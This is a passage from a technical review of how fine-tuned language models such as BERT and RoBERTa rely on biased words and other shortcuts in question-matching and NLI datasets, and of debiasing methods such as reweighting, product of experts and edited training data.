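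This comparison makes the models look less capable than they are, because the program would never find a match. Nearly every type of edit in DuQM produces pairs with only one label, so the accuracies Zhu and colleagues report for each type also show how BERT did on each label. BERT scored 66.6 per cent overall. It recognised about 75 per cent of the matching pairs and 63 per cent of the others, an average of 69 per cent over the two labels, compared with 50 for the program. LCQMC's test set has equal numbers of both labels, so the 87 per cent there should be compared with 69 rather than 66.6. The different mix of labels explains only two or three points of the drop.

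The type of edit matters much more.

| Edit | Example | Correct label | BERT | RoBERTa, base | RoBERTa, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an adverb | why burp / why always burp | 0 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Add an adjective | types of apps / types of mobile apps | 0 | 23.5% | 26.9% | 18.1% |
| Swap words, new meaning | Beijing to Shanghai flights / Shanghai to Beijing flights | 0 | 14.5% | 26.8% | 52.0% |
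| Swap words, same meaning | eat fish with egg / eat egg with fish | 1 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 93.3% |
| Use the opposite adjective | fruit low in fat / fruit high in fat | 0 | 50.6% | 65.0% | 91.7% |
| Replace a place name | Shanxi customs / Shaanxi customs | 0 | 96.0% | 95.4% | 94.7% |
| Use a synonym for a noun | benefits of Chinese gooseberry / benefits of kiwi | 1 | 51.1% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

BERT does worst when one question contains all the words of the other. Edits that change the meaning by adding words or swapping their positions account for a fifth of DuQM's pairs but 46 per cent of BERT's errors. Word overlap is probably the cause. BERT is nearly always right when an edit replaces a place name, which leaves each question with a word that the other lacks.

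Some of these errors may reflect different standards for what counts as a match. LCQMC's annotators matched questions with the same intent, and someone who asks why they burp may want the same answer as someone who asks why they always burp. All six models Zhu and colleagues tested scored between 3 and 6 per cent on added adverbs. Such consistently wrong answers suggest that the models learned a looser standard from LCQMC than DuQM's annotators applied.

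Biased words can't account for the whole drop. They occur in 3,264 of DuQM's 10,121 pairs. If BERT kept its LCQMC error rate of 13 per cent on all the other pairs, it would have to do far worse than guessing on the biased examples, getting 72 per cent of them wrong, to end up with its overall score.

DuQM also only partly breaks the correlation between words and labels. Of its biased examples, 2,375 contain a word biased towards label 0. Since 72 per cent of all pairs have label 0, such a word would usually favour the correct answer even if it were unrelated to the labels in DuQM. Words biased towards label 1 are more likely to mislead, but they occur in only 1,095 pairs, 11 per cent of the set.

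On OPPO, whose questions come from a dialogue application rather than controlled edits, all three models score about 82 per cent, roughly ten points better than always answering 0. Biased words occur in a quarter of OPPO's pairs, about the same share as in LCQMC's test set. A change of source thus seems to lower accuracy less than DuQM's deliberate edits do. The same is true of NLI when the new data were collected in a similar way. BERT models that Ravuru and Srivastava trained on MNLI still scored 80 per cent on SNLI, whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote in much the same way.

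Artificial edits can exaggerate how unreliable a model is. Zhu and colleagues also used two programs, PWWS and TextFooler, which replace words with synonyms until a model changes its answer. The larger RoBERTa scored 58.1 and 57.1 per cent on the resulting pairs. It scored 81.5 and 87.8 per cent on test sets made with the same programs but reviewed for naturalness and labelled by people, compared with 87.7 per cent on LCQMC. Many of the apparent failures probably came from odd sentences or from synonyms that changed the correct label.

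### Three tests for fact verification and NLI

Schuster and colleagues built the symmetric set so that reading only the claim gives no advantage. Every claim and every piece of evidence in the set appears with each label, according to *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019).

| | Evidence: "The bridge opened two years late." | Evidence: "The bridge opened on the planned day." |
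|---|---|---|
| Claim: "The bridge did not open on time." | supported | refuted |
| Claim: "The bridge opened on time." | refuted | supported |

The phrase "did not" now occurs once with each label. A classifier that gets only the claim has to give the same answer in both columns, so it can't score above 50 per cent.

BERT's 54 per cent is close to that. Mengnan Du and colleagues had attached an LSTM to BERT, and they suspect that it made the shortcut learning worse. It can't have made much difference here, because *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) reports 55.1 per cent for an ordinary BERT classifier and quotes 56.5 from earlier work. The particular sentences matter more, since the same model scored 62.4 per cent on a second symmetric set, also with 712 pairs, and that eight-point gap is too large to be chance.

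This score is the strongest sign in the first table that a model neglected one of the two sentences, but it does not show that single words were responsible. At least one of the two pieces of evidence about the bridge must be false, so a model that judged claims by facts learned in pretraining would also score about 50 per cent.

The hard subset of MNLI consists of the test pairs that Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. A model that used the hypothesis in the same way and ignored the premise would also score 0 on them, so BERT's 75 per cent is good evidence that it uses the premise. The three earlier networks that Gururangan and colleagues tested fell from 72.0, 74.1 and 77.0 per cent on one of MNLI's full test sets to 55.8, 59.3 and 64.1 on its hard pairs, a loss of 13 to 16 points compared with BERT's 9.

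Even those 9 points are not all due to shortcuts. Some of the pairs a classifier gets wrong are ambiguous or mislabeled, and these would lower the score of a model that compared every pair carefully. Deleting the easy examples also creates new correlations in the hard subset.

HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap. Half of its pairs are not entailments, so a model that relies only on overlap answers "entailment" every time and scores 50 per cent. BERT trained on MNLI did little better in two studies, scoring 52.2 per cent for Mengnan Du and colleagues and 52.0 for Yanrui Du and colleagues, but it scored 62.5 for Tu and colleagues. Tu and colleagues found that longer training raised accuracy on HANS, which may explain some of the difference. After training on SNLI, BERT scored 57.7 per cent, ERNIE 62.6 and the larger RoBERTa 74.3. These scores don't measure how a model treats individual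 words such as "cat" or "nobody".

### Negation groups in MNLI

Dividing one test set into groups is a cleaner way to study particular words. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, sorted MNLI's pairs into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Negation predicts contradiction across the dataset, so the cue is misleading in the two groups that combine negation with entailment or neutral.

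All six groups have the same crowdworkers, genres and labelling rules, which avoids most of the problems with DuQM. Sagawa and colleagues pooled MNLI's training and development data and randomly re-split them, with 30 per cent in the test set so that even the rare groups had enough examples. The smallest group, entailment with negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 0.7 per cent.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

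worst-group accuracy = min over groups *g* of (correct predictions in *g* / pairs in *g*).

With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT averaged 82.5 per cent accuracy overall and 65.7 per cent on the group where it did worst. It is easy to miss such a gap in an ordinary test score. If that group were also the smallest, raising its accuracy to the average would improve the overall score by only 0.12 points.

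After 20 epochs, BERT correctly labelled 99.9 per cent of the training pairs in its worst group, but what it learned from these exceptions did not carry over to new pairs. When training stopped after three epochs, test accuracy on that group was almost the same, at 66.0 per cent. Longer training helped on HANS, so it may help with word overlap more than with negation.

Some of the 17-point gap may come from sentences with negation being harder to understand, rather than from the shortcut. Difficulty alone should lower accuracy for all three labels when negation is present, whereas using negation as a sign of contradiction should raise accuracy for contradictions and lower it for the other two labels. An average and a minimum are not enough to tell these patterns apart.

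Ravuru and Srivastava's results support the shortcut explanation. In their version of the test, BERT did worst on neutral pairs with negation, where it scored 62.1 per cent. This fits their finding that negation in the hypothesis raises the probability BERT assigns to contradiction. That group had only 87 pairs, so its score has a standard error of about five points.

The link between negation and the label is even stronger in FEVER. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) counted the claims that contain negation or verbs with a similar effect. Evidence refutes 86.3 per cent of these claims and 17.1 per cent of the rest. The evidence does support some negated claims, such as "Luis Fonsi does not go by his given name on stage".

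### Is the model less confident when the cue misleads?

A classifier that made more mistakes on unfamiliar pairs would still be useful if it gave those answers low probabilities. A help desk could then send uncertain matches to a person. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 per cent of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.9 are correct.

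The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* predictions into *M* bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ₘ) − conf(*B*ₘ)|, for *m* = 1 to *M*,

where |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

A model can have an ECE of 0 without comparing the two sentences in a pair. Suppose it gives label 1 a probability of 0.94 whenever a pair contains "handy". On 100 new "handy" pairs from the same distribution as LCQMC, about 94 will have label 1, so the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The model is just as confident about the other six, which fall in the same bin. If only 28 of those 100 pairs had label 1, the proportion in DuQM as a whole, its ECE would be 0.66.

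ECE is always at least as large as the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. If BERT's average confidence on LCQMC equalled its accuracy there and did not change on DuQM, its ECE on DuQM would be at least 0.19. Yanrui Du and colleagues report only accuracy, so how far BERT's confidence falls on DuQM is unknown.

In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) studied calibration and shortcuts together by fine-tuning five models on eight tasks that involve classifying single texts, such as rating film reviews, sorting news and detecting irony. They counted a prediction as shortcut-cued if the words with the highest integrated-gradient scores were also among the top 5 per cent of words for the predicted label, ranked by local mutual information. They conclude that the better-calibrated models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, rely more on shortcuts than the worse-calibrated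 ones, such as DeBERTa and BART.

Averaging their results over the eight tasks gives little support for this.

| Model | Shortcut-cued predictions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 0.20 |
| DeBERTa | 82.8% | 0.21 |
| ALBERT | 82.2% | 0.19 |
| RoBERTa | 80.4% | 0.17 |
| BART | 79.6% | 0.20 |

RoBERTa has the best calibration and the second-lowest share of shortcut-cued predictions. The trade-off does appear on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, where BERT had the most shortcut-cued predictions and the lowest expected calibration error (ECE). Bihani and Rayz based their general conclusion on the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) divided by the share of shortcut-cued predictions. The models differ much more in F1 than in that share, so the ratio mostly reflects how well they did the tasks.

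The results better support the weaker conclusion that good calibration does not rule out reliance on cue words. On the news task, all five models had an ECE of 0.01, and between 92 and 97 per cent of their predictions were shortcut-cued. But the measure also includes legitimate evidence. It would count "awesome" as a shortcut in a favourable review, and "President" in an article about world politics. ECE does penalise correct answers given with too little confidence, contrary to what Bihani and Rayz write. A bin with 95 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent confidence adds to the error, as would one with 70 per cent accuracy and 95 per cent confidence.

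*Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), an earlier survey, cites findings that calibration gets worse on data from a new domain, and that smaller models are better calibrated than larger ones on familiar data but worse calibrated on unfamiliar data. For question matching, a direct test would be to compute expected calibration error (ECE) separately for pairs where a biased word favours the correct label and pairs where it favours the wrong one.

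### Do larger models do better?

Yanrui Du and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effects of model size and pretraining, because their RoBERTa differs from their BERT in both. Comparing two sizes of the same model is more informative. The table includes MacBERT, a Chinese variant of BERT whose pretraining replaces words with similar ones instead of a mask token. The DuQM results come from Zhu and colleagues, and the MNLI results come from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022).

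| Model, base to large | Ordinary test | Changed test |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | LCQMC: 87.2% to 87.7% | DuQM: 69.5% to 73.8% |
| MacBERT | LCQMC: 87.4% to 87.6% | DuQM: 70.3% to 73.8% |
| BERT | MNLI: 82.3% to 84.6% | MNLI, worst negation group: 66.1% to 70.6% |

In each case the larger model gains more on the changed test than on the ordinary one. However, the larger RoBERTa is much better than the base version at opposites such as "low" and "high" and at swaps that change the meaning, but worse when an edit adds an adjective. It is also worse when a swap and an opposite cancel out, as in "are men taller than women" and "are women shorter than men". Its accuracy on these pairs is 23 per cent, compared with 44 for the base model, although there are only 49 of them. Part of its success with swaps may therefore come from answering 0 more readily when the word order changes.

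Shrinking a model tends to make it less reliable when the words no longer match the labels. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (2024) found that worst-group accuracy on MNLI, the accuracy on the group of examples a model handles worst, falls as BERT models get smaller. Removing weights from a BERT of fixed size generally lowers it too. A small BERT trained on two of MNLI's three labels at a time had a worst-group accuracy of 77.3, 51.1 or 82.6 per cent, depending on the pair of labels, while its average accuracy stayed between 81 and 87 per cent. *Learning from others' mistakes* found that the very small TinyBERT scored only 43.1 per cent on FEVER's symmetric set. The score can fall below 50 because the model can also answer "not enough info", which is always wrong on that set.

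Better pretraining can help without adding layers. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI. On HANS, BERT scored 52.4 per cent and RoBERTa 74.5. They also removed contradiction cues from the data, and three of the removals that affected BERT had little effect on RoBERTa. In the worst negation group, RoBERTa scored 71.3 per cent and BERT 62.1, but the group has only 87 pairs, so the difference is eight answers.

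The order reversed on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Ravuru and Srivastava divided it into 16 groups by label and by which of eight groups of people a comment mentions. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7 per cent and BERT's was 59.0. The study of compressed models also found a reversal on CivilComments, where smaller models did better in the worst group. Using a stronger model therefore does not always reduce reliance on shortcuts. It may compare two sentences better, and so rely less on cues in NLI, yet still learn that comments mentioning a certain group are often toxic.

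### Prompted language models and other sources of cues

These encoders have at most a few hundred million parameters. Bihani and Rayz's survey calls such models large language models, but the term now usually means much larger text generators, which can label a pair from written instructions without fine-tuning. The source of a cue matters for these generators.

- A cue from the task's training set is the kind that "handy" represents. A language model can learn it if someone fine-tunes the model on LCQMC.
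- A cue in the prompt comes from the worked examples that a user supplies. If every matching example contains "handy" and no other example does, the model may copy that pattern for the next pair.
- A cue from pretraining comes from text the model has already learned. It may have memorised a benchmark's labels, or it may judge a claim by what it knows about the subject and disregard the evidence.

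If a model has never trained on LCQMC's labels, a low score on DuQM can't be due to LCQMC's biased words. To look for cues in the prompt, researchers could keep the test pair fixed and change the worked examples. To look for cues from pretraining, they could keep the claim and change the evidence, as the symmetric set does, or replace real names with invented ones.

Language models can learn cues from task training, as the agents in *Spurious Tool Use* did. When a model works from a prompt, it is harder to tell where the cues came from. In Elazar and colleagues' test, adding nine MNLI examples to the prompt made GPT-3 rely less on the premise. The examples could have supplied new cues or triggered recall of memorised labels. Repeating the test with pairs written after the model's training would rule out memorised labels. Neglect of the premise is not inevitable, since Flan-T5-XL hardly showed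 it without examples in the prompt. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so these results do not indicate the error rates of current ones.

Preference data are another possible source of shortcuts. Developers often train language models with a reward model, which scores replies and can pick up cues from the preferred and rejected replies it learns from. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the first stages of UNMASK to RewardBench2, a benchmark for reward models. In one of its six parts, nine of the ten strongest cues concerned length or formatting rather than particular words. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal always marked the preferred reply, with an odds ratio of 161. That cue is not necessarily spurious, because refusing may be the right response to a dangerous request. They ran this analysis without a reward model, so it does not show whether any model relies on these cues.

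## Can training or new data reduce the reliance on biased words?

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a pair that can be classified from one word the same weight in the loss as a pair that requires comparing the two sentences. Researchers have tried giving the easy pairs less weight, and they have also tried changing the pairs themselves.

### Less-Learn-Shortcut

Yanrui Du and colleagues call their method Less-Learn-Shortcut (LLS). It gives every biased word a score, combines these into a score for each biased example, and turns that score into a weight in the loss. The score of a word *w* is

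*b*(*w*) = *d*(*w*) + α*f*(*w*).

Here *d*(*w*) is the word's biased degree for whichever label it favours, *f*(*w*) is the number of training examples that contain it, and α sets how much frequency matters.

An example's score is normally the average over its biased words. The exception is for pairs where word overlap favours one label and the biased words favour the other. The score is then that of the biased word with the lowest degree. Such a pair is harder to solve by shortcuts, since the two shortcuts disagree, and the lower score lets it keep more of its weight. The weight of a biased example *e* is

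weight(*e*) = 1 − β · (*b*(*e*) − min *b*) / (max *b* − min *b*),

where the minimum and maximum are over all biased examples and β is the largest possible reduction. Unbiased examples keep a weight of 1.

Du and colleagues do not report α or β, so the three invented pairs below use α = 0.001 and β = 0.5, and assume that example scores run from 0.80 to 1.10. The real counts for "handy" and "float" give them scores of 0.978 and 1.005. "Lake" is an invented biased word with label 0 in 40 of its 50 pairs, so it scores 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.850.

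| First question | Second question | Label | Biased words | Overlap favours | Example score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a handy way to peel garlic? | What is a handy way of peeling garlic? | 1 | handy | 1 | 0.978 | 0.70 |
| Does ice float on a lake? | Which lake is the deepest? | 0 | float, lake | 0 | 0.928 (average) | 0.79 |
| Does ice float on a lake? | Does oil float on a lake? | 0 | float, lake | 1 | 0.850 (minimum) | 0.92 |

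The two "lake" pairs contain the same biased words, but the pair about oil keeps more weight because overlap favours the wrong label there. The exception makes no difference in a pair with only one biased word.

LLS scores a word by the label it favours, not by the label of the pair. A "handy" pair with label 0 therefore also gets a weight of 0.70, although only two pairs contradict the cue in this way. If "handy" is the only biased word in all 35 of its pairs, they all lose the same fraction of their weight, and label 1 still has 33/35 of what remains. These pairs then matter less compared with other pairs, but "handy" predicts the label as well as before. Scoring each pair by the word's degree for that pair's own label would avoid this.

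### What LLS gained

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The first three columns are for models trained on LCQMC, and the last two for models trained on SNLI.

| Model | LCQMC | DuQM | OPPO | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +0.70 | +1.21 | −0.15 | +0.02 | +1.62 |
| ERNIE | +0.53 | +1.57 | −0.04 | −0.07 | +2.17 |
| RoBERTa | +0.88 | +1.32 | +0.21 | −0.12 | +0.57 |

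In Du and colleagues' own results, BERT and ERNIE do slightly worse on OPPO with LLS, although they write that LLS improves performance on all three question-matching sets. The drops are about 15 and 4 pairs out of 10,000, so LLS probably does no harm there, but it doesn't clearly help either. The OPPO result matters because OPPO contains real questions from another source, which are closer to what a deployed classifier would face than DuQM's controlled edits.

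The gains on DuQM amount to 120 to 160 more pairs classified correctly. BERT reaches 69.2 per cent accuracy and ERNIE 71.7, so both still score below a program that always answers "no match". Because most of DuQM's pairs are labelled "no match", a model that gave that answer slightly more often would gain accuracy without comparing the questions any better. Du and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which can't rule this out.

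They also tested LLS without the exception for word overlap. On LCQMC's own test set, that version changed accuracy by between −0.02 and +0.26 points. Adding the exception raised accuracy by about another 0.6 points for every model, a surprisingly large gain for a rule that only matters in pairs with several biased words. Most of the improvement on that test set therefore seems to come from protecting pairs that contradict word overlap.

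Only 993 training pairs in MNLI contain a biased word, so LLS has almost nothing to reweight. BERT's score on HANS rose from 52.0 to 52.2 per cent.

### Training alongside a bias-only model

A bias-only model can identify easy pairs without a list of words. For NLI, it is often a classifier that takes only the hypothesis as input. One way to use it is to multiply the main model's loss on each pair by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label.

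Another way is a product of experts, which multiplies the predictions of the two models during training:

*p*(label) ∝ *p*(label, main model) × *p*(label, bias-only model).

The loss applies to the product of the two models' predictions, but training adjusts only the main model. If the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability, the product is nearly right and that pair changes the main model little. After training, the main model makes predictions alone.

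The word "handy" shows how a product of experts differs from LLS. It appears in 35 pairs, 33 of which have label 1. Suppose the bias-only model gives label 1 a probability of 33/35 whenever the word appears, while the main model starts at 0.5. A model's weight for a word grows in proportion to its total error on pairs where the word favours the correct label, minus its total error on pairs where it doesn't. Ordinary training therefore starts with a push of 33 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 15.5 towards using "handy". With a product of experts, the error is 2/35 on each of the 33 ordinary pairs and 33/35 on each of the two exceptions, so the push on the main model to use the word is 33 × 2/35 − 2 × 33/35 = 0.

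This only works if the bias-only model's probabilities are accurate. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, weighted each NLI pair by 1/*P*, where *P* is the probability of the correct label given the hypothesis alone. In theory this balances every cue in the hypotheses. For a cue as strong as "handy", each exception would get a weight of 17.5. But if the true probability is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001, the pair gets ten times the weight it should. So they used 1/((1 − ε)*P* + ε) instead, which limits the largest weights.

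With ε at 0, the method overcorrected. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the reweighted MNLI data had an AUC of 0.44 on ordinary MNLI pairs. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with a given label above a random example without it. An AUC of 0.44 is worse than guessing, which means that some cues had reversed.

With ε at 0.01, the cues in SNLI's hypotheses became nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues used DIIN, a network older than BERT, and its accuracy on SNLI fell from 87.0 to 78.9 per cent. On two datasets in which people had labelled automatically paired sentences, its accuracy rose by only about 0.6 points. Losing accuracy that came only from cues would be welcome, but a model that had learned to compare the sentences should still get most of the pairs right that a hypothesis-only classifier does. DIIN lost 12.8 points on those pairs and gained 1.6 on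 the pairs that the classifier gets wrong.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports a much smaller drop in accuracy for ELECTRA-Small on SNLI, from 89.3 to 89.1 per cent, while agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9 to 45.0 per cent. The study divides each pair's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence, rather than multiplying predictions as its title suggests. It does this whichever label the confidence favours, so, like LLS, it also reduces the weight of exceptions.

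The study also gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7 per cent in some places and 45.8 in others. The higher figure can't apply to these results, because two models that were right on 89.1 and 57.7 per cent of the same pairs would agree on at least 46.8 per cent of them. If the lower figure is right, even a perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model 45.8 per cent of the time, so the debiased model shows no excess agreement. But Román Jaimes reached 61.6 per cent with the same architecture, so a classifier that weak has learned only a small part of SNLI's cues, and the result is poor evidence about the rest.

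### Softened targets

Mengnan Du and colleagues change what the model tries to predict. Their method, LTGR, first trains a teacher model in the ordinary way. It then flattens the teacher's probabilities according to each pair's shortcut score *b*, which runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the attribution and early-learning measures described earlier:

*s*(label *j*) = *p*ⱼ^(1 − *b*) / Σₖ *p*ₖ^(1 − *b*).

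If *b* is 0, the probabilities stay as they are, and if *b* is 1, all labels become equally likely. Suppose the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each. With *b* at 0.5, the correct label's probability falls to 0.68. The student, a new model with the same architecture, then trains on a mixture of 80 per cent softened probabilities and 20 per cent true label. Its target for the correct label is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.68, or 0.74, compared with 0.92 if *b* were 0. The student is therefore trained to be less confident about pairs that a shortcut can solve.

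The table compares the methods on the 35 "handy" pairs, assuming that LTGR gives them all the highest shortcut score, which makes the target for the correct label 0.6. The last column shows the probability of label 1 that a model would learn to predict from the word alone.

| Training method | Initial push towards using "handy" | Final probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.5 | 0.94 |
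| LLS, with a weight of 0.70 | 10.9 | 0.94 |
| LTGR, with *b* = 1 | 3.1 | 0.59 |
| Reweighting by 1 − *p* | 0 | 0.50 |
| Product of experts | 0 | 0.50 |

In practice, the methods differ less than this. Mengnan Du and colleagues compared three of them on BERT, with these changes in percentage points:

| Method | MNLI | MNLI hard subset | HANS | FEVER | FEVER symmetric set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
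| Reweighting by 1 − *p* | −0.66 | +1.45 | +5.13 | −0.78 | +2.36 |
| Product of experts | −2.01 | +1.70 | +6.40 | −2.75 | +4.08 |
| LTGR | +0.19 | +1.74 | +5.86 | +0.36 | +3.87 |

LTGR gains about as much as a product of experts, without lowering scores on the ordinary tests. Its advantage may come partly from learning from a teacher model, which often helps regardless of shortcuts.

A control experiment casts doubt on the results in the HANS column. Mengnan Du and colleagues randomly reassigned the shortcut scores to other pairs, so the method softened the wrong pairs' targets. BERT's score on HANS still rose by 3.1 points, more than half the gain from the real scores. On the hard subset, the shuffled scores lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, so there it did matter which pairs' targets the method softened.

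Mengnan Du and colleagues also tried LTGR on the planted quotation mark that had made DistilBERT predict "entailment" every time. With LTGR, the model correctly classified 30 per cent of the marked contradictions and 18 per cent of the marked neutral pairs. The mark still determined most of the predictions, and the researchers acknowledge that their models still rely on shortcuts to some extent.

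### Forgotten examples and balanced groups

Retraining on forgotten examples does not require knowing what the shortcut is. An example is forgotten if the model labels it correctly at some point in training and incorrectly later. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains again on these examples alone.

Yanrui Du and colleagues compared this with LLS. On SNLI, BERT forgot 55,696 training pairs, about a tenth of the total, and retraining on them raised its HANS score by 3.8 points, more than twice the gain from LLS. ERNIE gained 2.6 points, and RoBERTa, which forgot only 37,466 pairs, gained 0.3. The method did less well on question matching, where it raised accuracy on DuQM by 0.2 to 1.5 points but lowered it on LCQMC by 0.3 to 1.1. Reweighting with a bias-only model lowered BERT's DuQM score by 0.2 points and raised ERNIE's by 1.6.

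Group-based retraining requires researchers to specify the cue in advance. It sorts the training pairs by label and by whether the cue is present, then takes equal numbers from each group so that the cue no longer predicts the label. Retraining can adjust the whole model or only its last layer. The method suits a common cue like negation. For a rare word like "handy", it would leave only two matching and two non-matching pairs, so researchers would have to treat many rare words as a single cue.

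Ravuru and Srivastava ran the broadest recent comparison, defining the groups by the cues that UNMASK had found. Their products of experts use a small bias-only model whose only input is which cues are present. The best version for NLI also weights pairs to counter each cue's link with the label. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Training method | BERT on HANS | RoBERTa on HANS | BERT, worst negation group in MNLI | BERT, worst group in CivilComments |
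|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4 | 74.5 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 71.3 | 66.0 |
| Product of experts with group weights | 65.0 | 78.6 | 73.2 | 64.7 |
| Balanced groups, whole model | 56.8 | 76.7 | 68.6 | 67.0 |
| Balanced groups, last layer only | no gain | no gain | 37.9 | 71.8 |
| Extra weight on an earlier model's mistakes | 58.2 | 72.5 | 62.5 | not tested |

The best method raises BERT's score on HANS by 12.58 points and RoBERTa's by 4.08, and lowers BERT's score on MNLI by at most 1.2 points. These improvements are real, because the models still recognised more than 97 per cent of the entailments in HANS and so can't simply have switched to rejecting everything. But BERT started from a very low level, and its accuracy rose from 1 per cent to 19 when the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise but did not follow from it. Results also varied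 considerably between training runs.

The ranking reverses on CivilComments, where retraining only the last layer works best. On MNLI's negation groups, the same method cuts BERT's accuracy from 62 to 38 per cent. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that BERT's existing features already separate toxic comments from others, so a new last layer is enough, whereas NLI's cues involve all three labels and correcting for them requires changes deeper in the network. A developer can't choose a method for question matching based on its results on another task.

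Their comparison gives another reason to be careful with HANS scores. In one training run, they built the bias-only model from the ten single words with the highest PMI instead of UNMASK's cues, and BERT still scored 60.5 per cent on HANS. HANS tests word overlap, which a list of ten words cannot express. Together with the shuffled scores in LTGR, this suggests that many changes that discourage confident answers on easy pairs raise HANS scores. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that a model relies less on the particular words a method targets.

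A more direct check is to apply UNMASK's edits to pairs set aside from training and measure how much the prediction still changes. For BERT on MNLI, retraining the last layer reduced the average shift by 62 per cent and a product of experts reduced it by 52 per cent, so between a third and a half of the measured reliance remained. Retraining the last layer reduced reliance the most but also did very badly on the negation groups, so a model that relies less on a cue doesn't necessarily compare the sentences better.

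### Removing examples

A simpler idea is to delete the pairs that a shortcut can solve. Gardner and colleagues examined a filtered version of SNLI that keeps "ambiguous" pairs, for which a model's confidence in the correct label varies during training. Earlier work had found that models trained on such pairs generalise better. The filtered data had far fewer words significantly correlated with a label than a random sample of the same size, and both mild and extreme correlations were less common.

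Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting examples can also create new cues. Removing the 33 pairs that the "handy" rule solves leaves only the two exceptions, both with label 0, so "handy" becomes a cue for that label. Deletion could also remove every example of a word as one-sided as "nobody" in SNLI, and a model would learn nothing about that word from fine-tuning.

Deleting a pair also deletes all its other words. Suppose "garlic" occurs in 60 pairs, 35 of them with label 1, as LCQMC's base rate predicts. If the filter removes 20 of those 35 because they also contain "handy", only 15 of the remaining 40 have label 1. "Garlic" was uninformative before filtering but is now a cue for label 0. A dataset maker would therefore have to recount every word after filtering, and might need to filter again.

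### Editing and generating examples

Edits can balance a word without throwing pairs away. Gardner and colleagues worked out when this succeeds. If a word has label 1 in a share *p* of its pairs, and a share *s* of the edits change the label while leaving the word in place, then the share among the edited pairs is

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*.

For a biased word, this equals one half only if *s* is one half. Their advice is therefore that edits should change the label about half the time. The condition applies to the edited pairs by themselves. If training also includes the originals, the arithmetic is different, as the share of label 1 for "handy" shows:

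| Share of edits that change the label | Edited pairs only | Originals and edited pairs together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| All | 0.06 | 0.50 |

Gardner and colleagues checked two existing sets of edits. BoolQ pairs a yes/no question with a paragraph, and for the median word in the edited questions, 43 per cent of the edits had changed the answer. Many words in the original questions were significantly linked to "yes", but almost none were in the edited ones. For film reviews, every edit had changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words linked to a label as the originals. Editors probably turned a favourable review into an unfavourable one by replacing words like "great", which would leave those words linked to the same labels.

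The mathematics also assumes that the choice of words to edit is unrelated to whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues doubt that human editors can choose words this way. If editors usually changed a label by adding "not", for instance, they would create a new cue.

Román Jaimes avoids part of this problem by using a language model to edit the premise while leaving the hypothesis unchanged. The method finds two-word phrases in SNLI's hypotheses that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is". GPT-5-mini then edits the premise slightly so that the correct label changes. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", it changes a premise about two boys on a trampoline so that they are indoors. Two language models check each edit, and the method keeps only the edits that both accept.

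The fine-tuning set contained 14,631 original pairs, their edited versions and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, which changed every epoch. ELECTRA-Small's consistency, the share of cases in which it labelled both the original and the edited version correctly, rose from 63.5 to 81.0 per cent. Its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4 to 88.4 per cent. Without the ordinary pairs, consistency rose just as much but accuracy fell to 84.1 per cent, so including them prevented most of the loss in accuracy.

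The gain in consistency is partly due to the test edits resembling the training edits, since the same procedure produced both. For example, no edit is labeled neutral, so a model can do better on the edited pairs just by learning to predict neutral less often.

The edits also leave some cues in place. "Nobody is" now appears with contradiction half the time and entailment the other half, so it still rules out neutral. A phrase that always appeared with neutral, such as "tall human", now has that label in half of its pairs and each of the other two in a quarter, so it is still a useful cue for neutral.

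A language model can also write new pairs from scratch. Wu and colleagues did this for NLI in 2022, using Gardner and colleagues' *z*-statistic to help choose pairs that would not add to existing correlations. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that someone still has to specify which features to control. Adding 31 non-matching pairs would even out the labels for "handy", but LCQMC has almost 16,000 biased words, and every new question also adds other words.

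### Does the bias leave the model?

A model can stop relying on a cue and still carry information about it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) measured how easily a classifier could recover known biases from a model's internal vectors. The more strongly training had pushed a model towards unbiased predictions, the easier the biases were to recover.

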